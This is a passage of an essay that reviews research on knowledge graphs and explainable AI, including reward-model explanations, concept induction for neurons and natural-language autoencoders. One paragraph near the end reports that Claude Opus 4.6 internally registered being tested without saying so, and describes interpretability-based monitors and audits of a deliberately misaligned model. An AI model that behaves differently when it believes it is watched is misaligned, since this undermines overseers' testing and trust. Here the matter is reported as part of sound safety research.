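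The graph changes the prediction as well as explaining it, since without it the system would have reported no boat. The explanation is therefore partly faithful, because if the system justifies "paddle" by pointing to the boat, that link did help raise the score from 50% to 74%. The first 50 points came from the network, whose reasoning, according to the patent, generally cannot be explained to a person. A user who read only the sentence about boats and paddles might mistake it for the whole reason.

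The adjusted score is also harder to interpret. Thales Canada defines a confidence score by how often such identifications have been right in the past. After a program adds points for links, a score of 74% no longer has that meaning unless someone checks that about 74% of such detections are correct. The patent reports no such check and no test of whether the graph makes the detector more accurate.

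I think it could make some errors worse. If the network mistakes a log for a boat and a branch for a paddle, each mistake supports the other, and the user gets a plausible reason to believe both. It could also score out-of-place objects too low. The patent lists obstacle detection in front of trains among its uses, but a sofa on a railway track has few links to its surroundings. Its score would not rise and might fall, even though the driver needs to know about objects that don't belong there.

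### Language models at J.P. Morgan

Knowledge graphs became less prominent in Lécué's work after he moved to J.P. Morgan in 2022. ML Anthology lists 14 of his papers from 2023 to 2025, and most of their titles concern other subjects, such as feature attribution, fairness and language models. *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification*, from 2024, is one exception. Two papers on language models retain some of the earlier approach. Both give his affiliation as J.P. Morgan AI Research, and the group's own list, *Research Papers*, includes the second under January 2025. There is no public sign that he has moved since.

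*KnowHalu* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) checks a language model's answer in two stages for hallucinations, which are false or irrelevant statements. In the first stage, a language model is asked to extract the specific information that the question asked for. If the question is about the main language of Barcelona, "European languages" is a true answer, but it fails this stage because it doesn't name a specific language.

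Answers that pass go on to a factual check. A language model breaks the question into simple steps, and the program retrieves Wikipedia passages for each one. If the question is who composed the music for the 1977 space film with Luke Skywalker, the first step is to identify the film as *Star Wars* and the next is to find its composer. The program condenses the passages into two forms, ordinary sentences and triplets such as (Luke Skywalker, first appeared in, *Star Wars*). A language model then judges the answer against each form. If it is unsure with one form and more confident with the other, the program uses the more confident verdict.

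The triplets have the same form as links in a knowledge graph, but the program uses no other part of one. A language model writes new triplets for every question, without an ontology to fix the vocabulary or support inference. Whether the triplets help depends on the model. The table gives the accuracy on test sets in which half the texts contain hallucinations, so guessing would score 50%. For the questions, the program had to find its own passages in Wikipedia.

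| Task and model | Triplets | Sentences | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-3.5 | 69.60% | 65.25% | 72.05% |
| Questions, Starling-7B | 66.85% | 69.05% | 72.30% |
| Summaries, GPT-3.5 | 67.7% | 65.4% | 68.5% |
| Summaries, Starling-7B | 62.8% | 66.1% | 67.3% |

GPT-3.5 did better with triplets, while Starling-7B, a small open model, did better with sentences. Both models are now far behind the best, so these results may not hold for current models. The check for irrelevant answers made more difference than the choice between triplets and sentences. For Starling-7B, it added 7.2 points with triplets and 6.5 with sentences.

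The paper's main claim is an improvement of 15.65 points on questions and 5.5 on summaries over the best earlier methods. But the first figure compares KnowHalu using reference passages that came with the test (80.70%) with GPT-4 using no passages (65.05%). When KnowHalu had to search Wikipedia, its lead over GPT-4 was 7.25 points. Still, an earlier method with the same small model and the same reference passages reached only 61%, so the step-by-step checking seems to help a lot.

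KnowHalu records its questions, facts and verdicts in readable form, so a person can see why an answer failed the check against Wikipedia. It doesn't explain why the original model gave a wrong answer.

The second paper, *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* by Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), does explain a model. It examines why a reward model prefers one response to another. Reward models score possible responses to a prompt, and developers often use them in place of human preferences when training language models. The researchers have GPT-4o rewrite the preferred response to make it worse in one of 15 respects, such as helpfulness, clarity or harmlessness, and rewrite the rejected response to make it better in the same respects. They then test whether the reward model's preference flips when it scores the rewritten responses.

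Let r(x, y) be the reward for response y to prompt x, with y₊ the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one. A rewrite y₊′ of the preferred response is a counterfactual if r(x, y₊′) < r(x, y₋), because the rejected response now has the higher reward. Otherwise it is a semifactual, which shows that the change doesn't reverse the preference. If a model's preference often changes when a response is made more harmful, harmfulness probably affects its rewards.

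Jiang and colleagues tried this on three open reward models and three datasets. They measured how often the method found at least one counterfactual for both responses:

| Dataset | Their method | Best of the simpler methods |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 69% | 26% |
| Helpfulness | 80% | 21% |
| HelpSteer2 (longer responses) | 33% | 4% |

Most of the advantage comes from the rejected responses. The simpler methods change a text without trying to improve it, so they rarely turn a rejected response into a preferred one. For the preferred responses in the helpfulness data, one of the simpler methods did better, at 97% against 81%.

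Only one of the three reward models was trained on harmlessness data. Jiang and colleagues ranked the 15 attributes by how often each flipped a preference for harmless responses, and harmlessness was among the top attributes for that model. The other two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, but only 0.16 and 0.10 with the first model's. The explanations reflected a real difference between the models, which is evidence of their faithfulness.

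They also exposed a flaw in the same model. For a question about betting on dog fights, it rightly preferred a response that avoided answering, but it gave that response a higher reward when GPT-4o made it disrespectful or added false information. Jiang and colleagues found a similar preference for disrespect in two larger reward models. A developer could act on that, although the paper doesn't test whether the explanations help developers or anyone else.

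The main weakness is that a rewrite may change more than its label suggests. If GPT-4o makes a response less polite and also shorter, the reward model may be reacting to the length. The reaction would still be real, but it would be wrong to attribute it to politeness.

The method uses no ontology or knowledge graph. Its 15 attributes are a plain list, with no relations or rules connecting them. The researchers took some from earlier studies and others from language models' suggestions. Five years earlier, Lécué had called semantic layers essential to significant progress in explainable AI. With this method, he helped make some progress without one, unless the list of attributes counts as a semantic layer.

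## How other researchers judged and tested the argument

The reviewers of Lécué's position paper were the first to judge its argument in print. *Semantic Web* publishes its reviews, and in the summer of 2019 the three reviewers of the first version each made a different recommendation.

Dagmar Gromann recommended accepting the paper. Most papers on the subject are only about neural networks, and Gromann found it "a pleasure to read" one that covered so many fields and presented each well. Among other things, Gromann suggested that knowledge graphs could also be used in training classical models, as they already were with neural networks.

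An anonymous reviewer recommended rejection. The reviewer thought Lécué had covered the challenges, existing approaches and limitations in each field well, but had not shown convincingly what knowledge graphs contribute or said clearly what he meant by a knowledge graph. The manuscript was nine pages long instead of the suggested five and still treated no field thoroughly. The reviewer thought the plan would suit a much longer survey or a book.

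Guilin Qi asked for a major revision. Qi mainly complained that Lécué rarely explained how a graph would make an existing method more explainable. The section on computer vision contained only questions, and another section covered its opportunity in a single sentence. Qi also objected that Lécué treated a knowledge graph as merely a graph, leaving out ontology techniques and information extraction (methods that pull facts out of text).

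The editor nevertheless asked for only a minor revision. An anonymous reviewer, presumably the same one as before, recommended accepting Lécué's second version and found it clearer and better at discussing the opportunities. Gromann again recommended acceptance. Qi was satisfied with the substance but asked for proofreading because some references were missing and some sentences were hard to parse.

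None of the three asked for an experiment or for a way to check that an explanation built from a graph matches what the model did. That is normal for a short overview in a journal's anniversary issue, but it makes their approval weak evidence for the claim that explanations need symbolic knowledge.

### Surveys and collections

The book that Tiddi and colleagues edited in 2020 is the most direct continuation of the position paper. Its chapters cover recommender systems, satellite images and programs that prove theorems, and two return to Lécué's subjects of abnormal expenses and transfer learning. The preface repeats his claim about causation, calling structured knowledge sources "designed to capture causation", but supports it no better than the paper does.

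One chapter tests readability. It describes two programs that help turn the formal languages of graphs and ontologies into ordinary sentences. The researchers evaluated the programs in surveys with 150 people and found that non-experts could interpret an AI system's actions with more than 91% of the accuracy of domain experts. The result is encouraging, but it also suggests that a graph's links aren't very readable until someone translates them.

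Two other chapters are more critical. According to one, explanations can create a false sense of control and transparency. The other covers identity links, which mark entries in two graphs as referring to the same thing. If a link wrongly equates the jaguar with the car, a program could refer to an engine when explaining a picture of the animal.

In their survey of the wider field, *Knowledge graphs as tools for explainable machine learning* (2022), Tiddi and Schlobach attribute the growing interest in combining graphs with machine learning mostly to their complementary strengths and weaknesses. Lécué's reasoning is similar.

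In *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, Confalonieri and Guizzardi make a more careful case that ontologies can provide a shared vocabulary for designing explainable systems, supply common-sense knowledge, and adjust the level of detail to the reader. They illustrate the last role with a program that predicts heart attacks. A doctor sees that the patient has asymptomatic chest pain and an "upsloping" segment on a heart trace, and that the risk is 89%, while a lay reader sees that the patient has high blood pressure and that the risk is high.

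The example shows how simplification can go wrong. Its ontology defines high blood pressure as the combination of those two findings, but doctors diagnose high blood pressure by measuring it. The lay reader would therefore be told about a condition that the patient may not have and that was not part of the explanation given to the doctor. Confalonieri and Guizzardi intend only to illustrate a mechanism, and a better ontology would avoid this error. Still, a reader who needs the simple version is unlikely to notice such a mistake.

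They acknowledge that matching a model's data to an ontology takes human supervision and manual adjustment, and that there is no standard method for doing it. They also note that few researchers have tried to model causation in an ontology, and that knowledge graphs and decision trees may themselves need explaining. The field also has no agreed way to measure whether people understand an explanation or can use it.

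*The Role of Ontologies and Knowledge in Explainable AI*, by Confalonieri, Kutz and colleagues, introduces six papers for a special issue of the journal that published Lécué's paper. Some propose ontologies for areas such as chemistry, finance and cyberbullying. Others develop logical methods, including one that describes a black box's behaviour using rules written in a knowledge graph's vocabulary. The editors expect difficulties with scale and with forms of reasoning that ontologies don't handle well, such as counterfactuals.

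Neither overview cites the position paper, although Confalonieri and Guizzardi cite chapters of the 2020 book. Researchers have pursued the programme Lécué described, but they have mostly not debated his particular claims.

### A classifier that has to name the parts

Lécué wanted neural networks with meaning built into their design. *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues, 2021) describes a system of this kind, which classifies the style of façades in photographs of monuments as Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance or Baroque. One network finds architectural elements such as horseshoe arches and broken pediments. A second, much smaller network determines the style using only the list of elements found.

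This design makes the second step fairly easy to explain faithfully, because that step can only use the named elements to choose a style. In one example, the absence of a broken pediment contributed most towards "Renaissance". A heat map could hardly have shown this, because the picture contained no pediment to colour.

The knowledge graph comes in during training. It records which elements experts consider typical of which style. The program computes each element's Shapley value for each style and compares its sign with the graph. If g is 1 when the graph links an element to a style and −1 when it doesn't, and s is the Shapley value, the error is

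β = max(0, −g · s).

Suppose a horseshoe arch contributes 0.2 towards "Gothic", although the graph doesn't link the two. Then β is 0.2. The "linear" version of the method multiplies the first network's training penalty by 1 + β, or 1.2 here, and the "exponential" version multiplies it by e^β, or about 1.22. The program can do this separately for each detected element, or use the largest error in an image for all of them.

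Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues then counted the links on which the model's attributions and the expert graph disagreed. They call this a measure of interpretability.

| Training | Accuracy | Disagreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Without the graph | 86.8% | 0.93 |
| Linear, by element | 86.3% | 0.69 |
| Linear, by image | 87.2% | 0.55 |
| Exponential, by element | 88.6% | 1.16 |
| Exponential, by image | 88.6% | 1.09 |

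The best version cut the disagreement by about 40% without reducing accuracy, but the exponential versions increased it. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues suggest that the exponential penalty concentrates on extreme errors. That is possible, but the two penalties are almost the same for small errors, and the Shapley values in their worked example are all 0.16 or less. Since they give one figure for each version and acknowledge that training is partly random, some of the difference may be chance. Running each version several times would show whether it is.

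Most of the gain in accuracy also came from naming the parts, which doesn't require a graph. An ordinary network that went straight from photograph to style reached 84.9%. The two-step system reached 86.8% without using the graph in training, and 90.4% with a better detector. A classifier that applied the expert graph directly to the detected elements reached only 54.8%. For the graph, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues considered a full ontology but decided they needed only the relation "part of", so the experiment doesn't test the inference that Lécué counts among the main advantages of knowledge graphs.

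Their measure shows whether the model's reasons match an expert's, which matters because a model with odd reasons may fail on unusual buildings. But an odd reason can be easy to understand, and the researchers didn't ask art historians or anyone else to use the explanations.

### Names for hidden neurons

Pascal Hitzler's group at Kansas State University has come closest to testing the figure in Lécué's manuscript, in which neurons correspond to nodes in a graph. Hitzler edited the 2020 book with Lécué and Tiddi. His group uses concept induction, which searches an ontology for a description that fits one set of examples but not another.

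Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied it to an image classifier for ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. For each of the 64 neurons in a layer near the output, the first set contained the images that activated the neuron to at least 80% of its maximum, and the second contained those that activated it to at most 20%. People had already listed the objects in every image, and the program matched these objects to a hierarchy of about two million concepts taken from Wikipedia.

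The program scores a description by the share of images it sorts correctly. If 20 images activate a neuron strongly and 80 don't, a description that fits 19 of the 20 and wrongly fits 2 of the 80 scores (19 + 78)/100, or 0.97.

Dalal and colleagues then tested the descriptions on new pictures. For a neuron that the program had labelled "crosswalk", they collected 233 pictures from Google with that search term. The neuron was active for 89% of the first 186 pictures, compared with 29% of pictures found with other labels. The remaining 47 gave a similar result. Most labels failed the test, as only 20 of the 64 neurons reached the required 80% in the first round. For 19 of those 20, the second round confirmed that activity was significantly higher for the labelled concept.

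They compared concept induction with two methods that use no ontology. CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on pictures and text to choose from 20,000 common English words. For the other method, they gave GPT-4 the lists of objects and asked what distinguished the two sets.

| Method | Different labels confirmed | Neurons with a confirmed label |
|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-4 | 12 | 25 |
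| CLIP-Dissect | 5 | 8 |

Dalal and colleagues emphasise the first column and conclude that concept induction did best. GPT-4 did best by the second column, because it gave the same label to several neurons. GPT-4 also had less information, since its second set contained only one image for each kind of scene. A larger vocabulary helps describe the layer as a whole, but GPT-4 would more often have given a confirmed answer to somebody who wanted to know what a particular neuron responds to.

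They also argue that concept induction is preferable because its reasoning can be inspected, while GPT-4 is another black box. This difference matters less than it seems, because the test with new pictures can check a label such as "crosswalk" equally well whether a logical search or a language model proposed it.

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) repeated the work with a different network and set of images. Of the 64 neurons, 32 passed the first round and 29 also passed the second, so the earlier result wasn't limited to one network.

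Many of the neurons are not very selective, however. The one labelled "fence" was active for 99% of fence pictures, but also for 78% of the pictures found with other labels. Of the 32 neurons that passed the first round, 18 were active for more than half of the unrelated pictures. Labels can also be too narrow. The neuron labelled "bidet" may respond to bathrooms in general, and it would pass the test either way. Pictures of bathrooms without a bidet would help distinguish the two.

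The results support the first part of what Lécué's figure depends on, a match between neurons and concepts, for up to about half of a layer. But neither experiment switched off a neuron to see whether the classification changed, so the results don't show that the network uses those neurons in the way their names suggest.

### Asking people to choose

Hitzler's group has also tested explanations on people, which Lécué's 2018 papers did not do. *Concept Induction using LLMs* (Barua, Widmer and Hitzler, 2024) used 45 pairs of scene types, such as bakeries and apartment buildings, with eight photographs of each type. Each pair had three lists of seven concepts, meant to describe what the first set of photographs had and the second lacked. People wrote one list from the photographs, while concept induction and GPT-4 each produced one from the names of the objects in the photographs.

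Barua and colleagues recruited 300 people online and excluded 35 who failed more than one attention check. Each participant saw the photographs with two lists at a time and chose the better list.

| Comparison | Preferred | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| People or concept induction | People | 83% |
| People or GPT-4 | People | 69% |
| GPT-4 or concept induction | GPT-4 | 63% |

For the bakeries, concept induction gave "basket, bread, cake, ceiling, floor, person, wall". GPT-4's list began with "bakery shop" and "pastry display", and participants preferred it by 72 choices to 12. This result is awkward for Lécué's suggestion that a knowledge graph could replace several details with one broader concept, because GPT-4 named the broader concept while concept induction, the ontology-based program, listed details. A likely reason is that a hierarchy of kinds leads from bread to food and from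 cake to dessert, but not from either to a bakery.

But GPT-4 was less consistent. Concept induction won in 12 of the 45 pairs, sometimes by a wide margin. For a beauty salon and a forest path, GPT-4 included "public transport" among its concepts, and participants preferred the plain ontology-based list, which named only objects in the pictures, by 66 to 22. Barua and colleagues suspect that names such as "trolley car" in the data caused the error.

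Barua and colleagues report that participants in an earlier study with the same photographs found concept induction's explanations more meaningful than partly random ones, but preferred the human lists 87% of the time.

These studies measure how well a list describes two groups of photographs. They are good evidence about readability, and they give some idea of accuracy, since participants could compare the lists with the pictures. But participants didn't have to predict a classifier's answer or find its mistakes, so the studies don't show that either kind of explanation helps people use a model. They also don't test faithfulness, because a list can describe bakeries well while the classifier relies on something else. GPT-4 is also an old model, and it worked only from object names, so a current model that could see the photographs would probably do better.

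### Reading a network's activity as text

The language models in these experiments needed people to list the objects first. A newer approach skips that step and translates a network's internal activity directly into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the pair of programs, described earlier, that turn activity into text and back. Both start as copies of the language model they are meant to explain, and both receive a higher reward when the reconstructed activity is closer to the original.

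The training doesn't explicitly reward readable or faithful text, but the descriptions read like plausible interpretations and became more informative during training in all three models tested. When Anthropic examined its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and these agents did better than agents without it. Such evidence of usefulness is rare for the graph-based methods, although here the users were AI agents rather than people.

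A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which concepts a language model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, such as "Texas" when the model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They present the work as preliminary. Part of the improvement comes from filtering out spurious words, so a readable word from the lens is not always meaningful.

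Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains how these methods have changed the plans of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team used to aim mainly to explain a network completely by breaking it down into components that people can interpret. That has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and the company now runs monitors based on such tools in production. The need for these tools is also growing, because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. But the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

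This is further evidence that readable explanations don't require an ontology or a knowledge graph. Almost any explanation in words would count as symbolic if one argued that words are symbols too and that a language model has learned a great deal of human knowledge. Lécué's proposal to add semantic layers would then lose most of its meaning.

Curated facts may still be useful for judging the reasons that such a tool reports. Suppose the reported reason for classifying a façade as Gothic is its horseshoe arch. A researcher could test whether the model relied on the arch by covering it, without using a graph. But judging whether the arch is good evidence of Gothic style requires knowledge of architecture. An expert graph like the one for the monuments provides that knowledge in a form that historians can correct and a program can apply to thousands of cases.

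How well this works depends on the graph. CORDIS's *Efficient Explainable Learning on Knowledge Graphs*, a report on a European Union research project that ran until 2025, describes the graphs in real applications as often large, inconsistent and incomplete. Standard inference programs stop when they find a contradiction. The project built one that can find and reduce contradictions in graphs of more than a billion facts. Missing facts are harder to deal with, because if a graph has no link between an arch and a style, the model's reason may be wrong, or nobody may have entered the link.
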